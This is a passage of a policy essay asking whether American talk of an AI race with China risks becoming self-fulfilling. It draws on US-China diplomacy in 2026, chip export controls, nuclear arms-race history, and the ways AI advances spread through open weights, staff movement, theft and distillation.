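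Global Times went further in an article that the Russian state outlet Sputnik reprinted as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). By then the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had rejected a moratorium on AI development on the grounds that it would give China the advantage. The experts in the article saw no real difference between Johnson and Amodei. One of them, Ma Jihua, said American officials wanted to preserve their country's supremacy, while American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Another, Zhou Mi, thought Americans expect other countries to treat the United States as it would treat them.

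This reading has some basis, because Amodei was asking China to cooperate in a slowdown while asking Washington to keep China short of chips. To a country that is behind, a joint slowdown on those terms could look like an agreement to stay behind. Amodei told CBS that the hardest problem with his proposal was what to do if China did not slow down as well. So each side could find reason to doubt that the other would accept restraint on equal terms.

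But if both speeding up and slowing down count as containment, no American statement could be evidence against containment. Chinese leaders who thought this way would already expect the worst, so American politicians would find it hard to alarm them by talking about a race or to reassure them by dropping the word. The leadership is probably not so rigid. The experts whom Global Times quoted work on telecommunications and trade, and the newspaper was writing for the public. Chinese officials were negotiating with Washington about AI in the same week.

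Chinese state media have also published the argument that racing narratives are self-fulfilling. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, an article for the state magazine Beijing Review, Edemilson Paraná (2026) wrote that such narratives can become "performative" and compared American restrictions and China's drive for self-reliance to a security dilemma. Beijing has an obvious interest in the argument that Washington moved first, so its publication is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. Paraná's version is also more modest than the one about AGI, because China visibly pursues self-reliance in chips.

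### Agreements made while racing

American leaders kept saying throughout 2026 that they had to win the AI race, so the year's diplomacy tests whether such talk rules out agreement. Triolo wrote in 2025 that American policy would continue to block an international system for AI safety. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, seemed to confirm this when he wrote on social media that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. Yet by September Bessent was leading the American side in talks with China on AI.

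Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the first two meetings produced new bodies for trade and investment, a plan to cut tariffs and an agreement to communicate better about AI risks. In September the governments also created an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs. According to China's commerce ministry, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue as part of the trade talks and held its first round in September. The dialogue was largely a revival, since Biden's officials had met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI.

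Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told an audience in New York that he hoped the two countries would set up a channel for risk warnings and exchange standards for testing large models, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) on ifeng, a Hong Kong broadcaster's news site. After the meeting, he instead announced that the leaders had agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

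The two governments' accounts overlap without matching:

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September dialogue | "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet again by November | "AI Dialogue", to meet again in November |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Limits on AI, Shenzhen | Humans involved in all military decisions; "joint guardrails"; both leaders want moderate regulation | Closer coordination on safety risks, so that AI always stays under human control |
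| Chip rule of 16 November | Closes a loophole in existing controls | Breaks understandings between the two countries |

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes two official texts that give the dialogue different names, but the difference is harmless. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", so his officials call all AI "super intelligence", whether or not it is more capable than humans. An American document about a "super intelligence race" may therefore be about ordinary chatbots, which could confuse Chinese readers trying to work out what the US government wants.

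The difference over Shenzhen is more serious. Global Times (2026) describes Xi speaking of human control in general and reports no military agreement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement Bessent described was not in any written statement from the talks. Xi may have accepted the military version in private, or Bessent may have turned a broad remark into a specific promise. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained which actions would count as "major" or how anyone would check. Biden and Xi made a narrower promise in Lima in 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing.

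Trump still talked about winning. Frudd (2026), in The Epoch Times, reports that he spoke of "joint guardrails" at the same press conference where he said that "whoever wins SI wins". He was open to "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Bessent saw no contradiction because he thought keeping humans in charge of military operations had nothing to do with competition.

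Race talk evidently does not prevent every kind of agreement, but nothing the two governments have announced would make either of them slow down. An incident channel helps both countries whether or not they are racing, and military leaders can keep a human in the loop and still want the best AI in the world. Critics who say the narrative makes cooperation impossible are wrong, but those who say it prevents agreement on the speed of development could still be right. Chang Jun Yan, a scholar in Singapore quoted by 24tv.ua, thought in September that a deal on speed was almost impossible because AI had become central to national security. That would be an obstacle even if nobody in Washington talked about a race.

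### A chip rule three days before a summit

On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department restricted the renting of advanced American chips through data centres abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says suppliers now need a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Companies that train the best models use far larger clusters. The rule also requires licences to export such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

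Guo Jiakun replied the next day that Washington had stretched national security too far and violated understandings between the two countries. He said China would take "necessary measures" to protect its interests. Xi still welcomed Trump at the airport on 18 November and met him the day after. Evidently, China either did not consider the rule serious enough to give up the meeting or thought the meeting was the best place to deal with it.

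The rule also shows that an American measure can have several causes. Members of Congress had long wanted to close this gap, and the House had passed a bill to do so in January, but the timing probably owed more to a scandal. In the week before the rule, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had once led Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Rush Doshi, who directed China policy at Biden's National Security Council, said the controversy had driven the rule. None of these causes required a new Chinese push for AGI, although the controls it strengthened exist partly to keep an American lead in AI.

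Fear of Chinese retaliation can also delay American measures. In ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026), Trump suggests that Lutnick may have held back restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, China's past retaliation made Washington more cautious for a while. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Bessent's Treasury, which runs the AI dialogue, helped write the eventual rule, so the same officials were offering cooperation and tightening controls in the same week.

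The governments have kept talking since then. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. In a column for the Chinese business outlet Caixin three days earlier, Abiri argued that the dialogue should move on to what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the round produced anything. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that the United States was not pursuing "the strangulation of China". The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) also reports two rounds of military talks in November and slow progress on a memorandum to prevent accidents, partly because American officials disagreed. Colby could offer this reassurance without giving anything up, and Chinese officials could compare it with the chip rule.

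### When Washington loosened the controls

Washington's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a much better chip than the H20, is the closest thing to a test of what China does when American pressure eases. China continued its drive for self-reliance. Chinese companies ordered few of the chips, which Bessent attributed to their efforts to build their own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind". Beijing had also limited imports to protect those efforts.

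One explanation is that China would have wanted its own chips even without American pressure. Another is that the pressure did cause China's drive for its own chips, and that its effects last after it eases. Washington allowed sales of the H20 to China, blocked them, and allowed them again within a few months. After that, Chinese officials would be taking a serious risk by depending on the H200, even if current policy allows its sale. Both explanations fit what happened, so we can't tell from the H200 case which is right. If the second is right, reversing the policy that started a race may not end it.

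The most visible change in China's position on AGI is that the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions it. The plan came sixteen months after an American commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI and eight months after the Action Plan, so the order of events fits the self-fulfilling prophecy. But Chinese scientists had been promoting AGI to their government for years, and no official text cites the American statements as a reason.

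The evidence for a feedback loop is therefore much stronger for chips than for AGI. American controls gave Chinese companies more reason to buy and build Chinese chips, and Chinese progress then alarmed Washington, which added more controls. Each government could see its own actions as defensive. This could have happened even if nobody in either government believed in superintelligence, although some Biden officials apparently did. The loop might still contribute to an AGI race later, because China could compete without American permission if it had enough of its own chips.

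Chinese leaders may have reacted to talk of AGI in ways outsiders cannot see. Triolo thought in 2025 that officials in Beijing certainly knew of the American belief that the first country to build AGI would dominate, but had probably not thought through its implications. They have had more than a year to do so since. A decision to fund a secret project, or to reject a proposed safeguard, would not come up at a press conference. Public statements also cannot show how China would have acted if American officials had imposed the same controls without ever mentioning a race, because the controls and the race talk have nearly always come together. Only records of leaders' private discussions could come close to settling that question, and the records on AI are still closed.

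## Does the nuclear arms race support the warning?

Historians know far more about why the United States and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons than outsiders can yet know about decisions on AI. They have read secret memos and decrees from both governments, and can compare what leaders feared with what their rivals were doing. The congressional commission that called for an AGI Manhattan Project in 2024 took this history as a model, while critics of the racing narrative think it shows how mistaken fears can lead governments to build arsenals.

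### The race against Germany

The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. Many of those who raised the alarm in the United States and Britain were Jewish refugees from Europe, and they had good reason to worry. Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in 1938. The German government started a uranium research programme in April 1939, months before Albert Einstein's warning reached President Roosevelt, according to Quinn (2014), in *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*.

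The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that the fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, just as the Americans moved from research to production. That June Arthur Compton, who led the atomic laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no access to intelligence on German work. He assumed that German physicists were as good as American ones and might have started earlier. The assumption also helped his case for speeding up his own project, though Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine and, until 1942, not unreasonable.

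At about the same time, the Germans decided that a bomb would take an immense effort, more than they could spare, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. According to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, the physicist Werner Heisenberg later said that concern about an American bomb had changed the Nazi government's view of nuclear physics before this decision. But this concern never led to a German crash programme.

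British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while any real doubt remained. In February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that the United States was "probably in a race with the enemy". By June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November Samuel Goudsmit found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. He was the chief scientist of the Alsos mission, which followed the Allied armies into Europe to investigate German science. Groves was not fully convinced until the spring of 1945. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, where the bombs were being designed, because the race with Germany was over.

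This project, often cited as one that outlived its reason, had also acquired a new one. The United States was still at war with Japan, and in June 1943 Roosevelt and his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, had discussed using the bomb there. Wellerstein describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent against Germany to building a weapon for use against a country that had no bomb. Because the shift was gradual, there was no obvious moment when officials had to decide whether to continue.

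From the summer of 1942 the Americans were wrong to think that Germany was racing, but their work was secret and did not make Germany start, so this was not a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense. Their work did help start a race with the Soviet Union, because a working American bomb was bound to make other countries want one. The essayist Gwern argues in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* that once there were no serious German or Japanese rivals, the project's leaders should have asked what they would do after they succeeded.

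### What moved Stalin?

Soviet physicists thought of an atomic bomb before there was an American one to copy. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (February 1941) urged the military to take up atomic energy, citing research papers mostly published abroad. The German invasion that June stopped nearly all Soviet nuclear research.

Early the next year the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics. According to a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books, he correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to warn Stalin that once the West had a bomb, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*.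 The episode suggests that saying less about AI might not calm a rival, because an attentive rival may find silence alarming too.

Spies gave Moscow better information than Flerov's guess. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview*, the historian who wrote the standard account of the Soviet bomb describes how little this information changed at first:

| Date | What Moscow had learned | What followed |
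|---|---|---|
| October 1941 | A British committee thought a bomb was possible within a few years | Nothing |
| September 1942 | Intelligence pointed to British and German work on a bomb | Stalin ordered a small project |
| May 1945 | Spies had supplied details of the American project | The project's leaders asked for about 400 more people |
| August 1945 | The United States had destroyed Hiroshima with one bomb | Stalin ordered a crash programme |

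The war explains only some of the delay. When the British report arrived, the German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the report was a trap. As late as September 1944, Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, was pleading with Beria for more support, in a letter the Wilson Center has published. But in May 1945, with Germany defeated and plenty of intelligence in hand, Beria and Kurchatov still asked for only a modest expansion of the project.

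Two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945), which Stalin chaired, put Beria in charge of a Special Committee to build the bomb, find uranium and direct spying on foreign atomic work. In January 1946, although the country had just lost 26 or 27 million people in the war, Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense. By 1951 the project involved over 600,000 people, many of them miners. The first Soviet bomb exploded on 29 August 1949.

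American talk of an atomic race cannot have caused the Soviet programme, because there was no public talk of one before August 1945. Secrecy made the physicist Flerov suspicious, but apparently persuaded nobody in power. Knowing that rivals were working on a bomb was enough to prompt a small project. Holloway (1994) emphasises in *Stalin and the bomb* that the crash programme began only after Hiroshima had shown that a bomb could be built.

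It is harder to say whether Stalin reacted to the bomb's success or to its use on a city. The Americans first tested the bomb on 16 July, Truman hinted at it to Stalin at the Potsdam conference eight days later, and the Americans bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. In one account, Stalin ordered his scientists to hurry while he was still at Potsdam, but The New York Review of Books gives this little weight because the account's source made many other errors. Holloway presents evidence that Stalin did not expect a war soon but feared that the Americans would use their monopoly to dictate the terms of the peace. A working bomb would have given them that power even if they had only tested it in a desert.

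An academic review, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, objects that Holloway assumes Stalin made every important decision. It gives more credit to Beria, who directed the atomic spying and first told Stalin about the British and American plans. If the reviewer is right, the intelligence mattered partly because Beria was powerful and backed it, but the Soviet Union would still not have made the bomb its first priority without Hiroshima.

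If Beijing behaves as Moscow did, a working American AGI would do far more to start a Chinese crash programme than years of speeches about winning the race. AlphaGo's victories may have had a similar but smaller effect on China's 2017 AI plan.

### An offer that Stalin distrusted

In June 1946, ten months after Stalin's crash programme began, the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. Bernard Baruch, the American representative at the United Nations, described an authority that would control all dangerous atomic work and inspect every country. No government could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs before settling the details of inspection.

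The Baruch Plan required the weaker side to take the first risk. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own project while the Americans still had bombs, and the Americans would have known how to make more even after giving them up. The New York Review of Books reports that Stalin strongly suspected a scheme to make the American monopoly permanent. The Americans also had reason to distrust the sequence Gromyko proposed, because they would have disarmed without knowing what Stalin was building.

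Chinese commentators made a similar complaint about Dario Amodei's proposal for a joint slowdown in AI. The Baruch Plan is weaker evidence that a fairer offer would succeed. Holloway thinks Stalin would have rejected the plan even without the clause on vetoes, because he wanted his own bomb.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. In November, a secret committee told President Eisenhower that American bombers might be almost defenceless against a Soviet missile attack by 1959. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1960 John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" a theme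 of his presidential campaign.

| Source of the figure | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| US intelligence estimate of August 1958, for 1960 | 100 |
| The same estimate, for 1961 or 1962 | 500 |
| US intelligence estimate of September 1961, for that month | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Historians' usual figure for 1961 | About 4 |

The 1958 figures were estimates of what Soviet industry could produce if the government made missiles a priority, and politicians easily confused them with forecasts of what it would produce. The United States first obtained photographs from spy satellites in August 1960, and such photographs eventually settled the matter. By late 1961 the gap was clearly in America's favour, since the United States had dozens of ICBMs, more missiles on submarines and well over a thousand bombers.

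The missile gap is the nuclear case closest to the warning about AI, because Americans believed something false about a rival and built weapons in response. But the American missile programmes had begun before Sputnik or soon after it, and some of the largest decisions came after officials had begun to learn the truth. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no sign of a gap. The next month Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and more capacity to build Minuteman ICBMs. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines. The Air Force had wanted many more, and Kennedy could not easily cut the programme after campaigning on the gap.

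The Soviet Union then built the force that Americans had feared. In 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for the American lead in long-range ones. After he had to withdraw them, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. In about 1967 the Soviet force passed 500 ICBMs, the number predicted for 1961 or 1962. It outnumbered the American force by about 1970 and had roughly 1,600 missiles by the mid-1970s.

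People have long disagreed about whether the American build-up caused the Soviet one. In a 1967 speech, McNamara described an "action-reaction phenomenon" in which each side's plans influenced the other's. He said the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter disputed this view in 1974, showing that for much of the 1960s American officials had predicted fewer Soviet missiles than the Soviets went on to deploy, and that American spending on strategic weapons had fallen. If exaggerated fears drove the race, officials should have predicted too many missiles and spending should have risen. Harold Brown, a later defence secretary, told Congress in 1979 that the Soviets kept building whether the Americans built or cut.

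McNamara's account fits the years around 1961 better, and Wohlstetter's fits the years after about 1965, when the American missile force levelled off and the Soviet one kept growing. The first Soviet ICBM took hours to prepare and needed an enormous launch site, so Khrushchev deployed very few and waited for a better one. This is another reason to doubt that the Soviets built hundreds of missiles only because the Americans did. They would probably have built a large force eventually, though American missiles and the humiliation over Cuba may have made it larger and brought it forward. It is similarly hard to tell how much of China's drive to make its own chips is a response to the United States.

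### How AI differs from the bomb

Compton inferred a German bomb project from German talent, much as some Americans now infer a Chinese state project from the skill and ambition of Chinese AI companies. His inference was more reasonable, because Germany was at war with the United States and a bomb had one obvious use. An American effort to beat China to AGI might also outlast its original reason, as the Manhattan Project did, and there would be more reasons to continue it.

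The urge to develop AI depends less on fear than the urge to build atomic bombs did, because AI makes money. Governments paid for the bomb and were its only customers, so they could in principle have stopped the work by ending the funding. They could not stop AI that way, because private investors and users pay for most of it. AI is also useful in medicine, farming and most other work. A country that gave up nuclear weapons could still have nuclear power, but a country that strictly limited AI would also lose some of its civilian benefits.

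AI is also harder to inspect, for a similar reason. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear technology is specialized and uses infrastructure that outsiders can observe. Military and civilian AI are often the same technology, so inspectors would need to look into both military and economic secrets.

A count of missiles ended the belief in a missile gap, but AI is harder to count, as Rendall and colleagues note, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. Chips are a partial exception. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the Kreps collection, thinks that countries can already make informed estimates of each other's computing power. They cannot easily see who controls it, what it is being used for or how efficient the methods are. A US defense secretary today could report that China has far fewer chips than the United States, but not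 that it has no AGI project. A false belief about Chinese AI could therefore last longer than the four years of the missile gap.

AI also has no equivalent of the first atomic test. The Soviet project was a major challenge for American intelligence, according to the National Security Archive's *Newly Declassified Documents Trace Beginnings of Superpower Nuclear Arms Race* (2019), and in 1949 the CIA still thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Yet within days of the explosion an American aircraft had collected radioactive dust from it, and within weeks nobody in Washington could seriously doubt that the Soviets had a bomb. Experts already disagree about whether AGI has arrived, and a company's announcement would not settle the argument. Without a clear test, there might be no single event like Hiroshima that sends every rival into a crash programme, but it might equally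 be that each impressive new model causes a smaller scare.

The AI competition has so far been more open than the nuclear arms race. Rendall and colleagues see less secrecy and less control of technology, and they take this as one reason to doubt that an AGI race between the US and China has begun. But Chinese leaders can read American boasts about AI in a newspaper, whereas Stalin had to rely on spies, so his reaction is weak evidence of how a government responds to public threats.

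### Would the second country be defenceless?

The Soviet Union got the atomic bomb four years after the United States and survived the delay. The United States did not use its monopoly to destroy the Soviet project or impose the settlement Stalin feared. People who expect AGI to give its first owner lasting dominance therefore need to explain why it would do what the atomic bomb did not. A common answer is that AGI could make a rival's nuclear weapons useless.

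The political scientist James Fearon argues against this in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He starts from Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they could destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before 1945, a small, poor country facing a determined great power needed a powerful ally. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Enormous economic growth from AGI would not change that.

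Fearon writes that a country could escape this situation only with a first strike that disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, so even a very intelligent machine could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could add decoys, choose plans at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. A perfect missile shield would not be enough, because an enemy could smuggle bombs into the country or deliver them by sea. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of worries about American missile defences.

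Fearon compares wars between great powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. He likens a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country that cares more about what is at stake can outbid a stronger one. If he is right, a country that comes second to AGI may lose money, influence and some lesser disputes, but not its independence. He concludes that the prospect of a rival reaching AGI first does not justify panic or very dangerous policies. In terms of the earlier payoffs, a secure nuclear force limits how much a country can lose by being left behind, so it can hold back with less trust in its rival.

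The argument should reassure Washington more than Beijing, because it applies to countries whose nuclear forces could survive an attack, and China's arsenal is much smaller than America's. Chinese leaders might respond to American progress in AI by building more missiles and submarines, and Fearon accepts that trying to restore deterrence this way would carry its own dangers. He worries more that AGI would help terrorists make biological or chemical weapons.

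The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published the opposite view, that the advantage of having AGI first would be so great that mutual deterrence would break down. Each side would then rush out an unsafe system to stop the other from winning. This follows if the winner can disarm everyone else, but Fearon disputes that and gives reasons. Rendall and colleagues raise a better objection. Fearon doubts the value of trying to define a superintelligence that humans cannot yet conceive of, and they reply that something can be hard to conceive of and still be likely. Fearon also admits that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. His case is strong for AI that resembles a very good general staff, but weaker for the kind of superintelligence people fear most.

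He may also be right but fail to convince the people whose decisions matter. The Soviet missile lead did not exist, but belief in it still influenced a presidential election and an arms programme. In the same collection, Karl Mueller warns that fear of a disarming strike could lead a country to attack first, even if such a disarming strike were technically impossible.

### Which parts of the warning hold up

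The history gives good support to the claim that governments overestimate rivals they cannot see clearly and spend heavily as a result, as happened with Germany after mid-1942 and with Soviet missiles after 1957. It also supports the claim that correcting the mistake may not stop the spending, because by then the weapons have other uses and other supporters.

There is much weaker support for the step that matters most to the warning about AI, in which one side's false belief leads the other side to race. Germany never responded to the Manhattan Project. Stalin responded to a weapon that existed and that the Americans had used, and the later Soviet missile build-up was only partly a response to the United States. None of these cases shows a government starting a race mainly because it heard a rival talk about one. Khrushchev's boasts come closest, since they helped speed up American missile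 production, but he was claiming that the Soviet Union was already ahead, and Americans had just seen a Soviet rocket put a satellite into orbit.

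## What changes if a rival can copy or steal the advance?

Soviet spies helped end the American nuclear monopoly within four years. AI might spread faster than the bomb, because companies sell access to their models, publish some of their methods and hire each other's staff. If a rival can reproduce AGI within months, a country gains less from being first and has less reason to race.

### Winning, and then what?

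In November 2024 Gwern put a question to supporters of an AI race in a forum thread, most of which Larks (2024), in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*, reproduces. He was addressing people who accept that American racing might make China race, but who expect the United States to win anyway. His argument has five premises:

1. The United States would probably reach AGI first, since it is easy to win a race that nobody else has entered.
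2. Its success would show other governments that AGI is possible and reveal part of the method.
3. They could borrow, steal or imitate the first system.
4. They would hurry, for fear that it would soon be too late.
5. China would therefore have its own AGI after a year, or two at most.

"Winning" would then give the winner a lead of a year or two, and Gwern asks what it would do with the time. It could hack Chinese AI projects, seek a United Nations ban on rival AGIs backed by air strikes, license the technology to China, or do nothing and enjoy a year of very fast economic growth. Gwern wants supporters of racing to choose one of these and explain why a real government would carry it out instead of settling for something easier. He mentions the mathematician John von Neumann's proposal to bomb Moscow immediately, which might have preserved the American nuclear monopoly but was never going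 to happen. He thinks asking the AGI for a plan would not help if its only workable plans are ones that people have already refused to carry out.

The fifth premise is the least secure. Gwern himself wrote in the same month, in *The State of Chinese AI*, that Chinese companies could easily match a model trained on 128 chips but might find it much harder to match one trained on a million. If he is right, the first AGI might keep its lead for longer than two years. The two views are compatible if a crash programme ordered by Xi Jinping could supply the chips and money that Chinese companies lack, but nobody knows how quickly it could do so.

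### A patient follower

Gwern was responding to the physicist Steve Hsu's account of a visit to China. In Gwern's summary, Chinese science discourages daring leaps but is excellent at following up other people's discoveries once the government sets a clear goal. Chinese leaders saw no need for a Manhattan Project because they could let the Americans make the breakthrough, catch up a few years later and sell the result more cheaply. Gwern wrote that China would be "the BYD to the Tesla", referring to the Chinese company that became Tesla's main rival in electric cars. Business writers call such a company a fast follower.

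Hsu himself described a China that was working to keep up and confident of staying close. Another contributor to the thread quoted him as saying that China had national plans for chips and data centres and would not fall "way behind in the race for AGI". Hsu then added that Chinese government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier of AI, though few top officials were visionaries about it. Gwern's account, in which China has hardly begun to try, fits much better with the claim that there was no race before Americans talked about one.

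The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* presents fast following as a deliberate Chinese strategy. On this account, China works to catch up in chips, copies or takes American models in the meantime, and tries to win on applications, where its factories and powerful state give it an advantage. This fits China's AI+ plan, which sets targets for how many people use AI products, but Beijing could follow this strategy and still intend to build the best models later.

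DeepSeek released R1 two months after Gwern's thread, and critics said it had proved him wrong. The forum post *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* accused him and others of confidently underestimating China. One of those criticised replied that R1 was impressive but had not advanced the frontier, and another commenter asked whether anyone had said that China could not follow quickly. Both are fair points about the frontier. One of the tests Gwern had offered was whether, eighteen months later, people would be using a Chinese model for the most demanding tasks because it was undeniably better. By May 2026 the best American models were still ahead. His prediction that there would be little demand for Chinese models was less accurate.

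A third reply, from Connor Leahy, bears directly on the self-fulfilling prophecy. Leahy, who campaigns for limits on AI, had once said there was "no appreciable risk" from non-Western countries. He answered that only Americans had been stoking the race at the time, and that other countries had joined since. He may be right, but someone trying to rescue a bad forecast would say the same thing. R1 cannot settle the question, because a company can catch up without its government having decided to race.

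### How advances spread

A leader can block some routes of imitation more easily than others:

| Route | What the follower gains | What the leader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that something works | Confidence to spend money on it | Hide the result |
| Publications and staff | Methods and experience | Publish less, pay more |
| Open-weight models | A complete model to run and modify | Keep the weights private |
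| Distillation | Some of a stronger model's abilities | Restrict access |
| Theft | Trade secrets, or the model itself | Improve security |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Distillation means training one model on a stronger model's answers, so it needs access to the stronger model but not to its weights.

The routes are hard to tell apart in practice. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that reasons step by step, and hid most of its reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which worked similarly. DeepSeek might have needed only to know that such a model was possible. But according to the law and policy site Just Security, OpenAI has told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees got around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models'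 answers. DeepSeek's researchers said in 2025 that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, though they acknowledged that their web data contained some AI-generated text.

Researchers also carry knowledge when they change jobs, usually legally. Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot AI, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, both returned to China from the United States. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, warns against generalising from such cases. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked on AI at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Driving Chinese researchers away to stop this transfer of knowledge would probably help China, since they make up more than a third of the top AI researchers in the United States.

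Open-weight models have mostly carried technology from China to the United States. Chinese companies release many of their best models for anyone to download, and Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted some of them, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by switching most of its work to a model from MiniMax in Shanghai. In a test of seven models on building a website for a fictional coffee shop, Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost $11.91 and Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99. Most of the seven produced a fully working site. American companies therefore cannot count on keeping all the customers their research attracts.

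So far, however, the followers have not made the fortunes predicted in Gwern's summary of Hsu, and it is hard to make money from a model that anyone can download for free. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours.

#### Distillation

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude models. AI companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic objected to competitors distilling Claude covertly and against its terms. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

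Anthropic made much larger accusations in September. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and said Alibaba had used them to train its Qwen models. Two days earlier, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of systematically mining American models since 2024.

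Anthropic first accused Alibaba of distillation in June. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from Global Times, whose article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime. Tian called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later accused SenseTime as well, saying it had trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors (*Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, The Free Press Journal, 2026).

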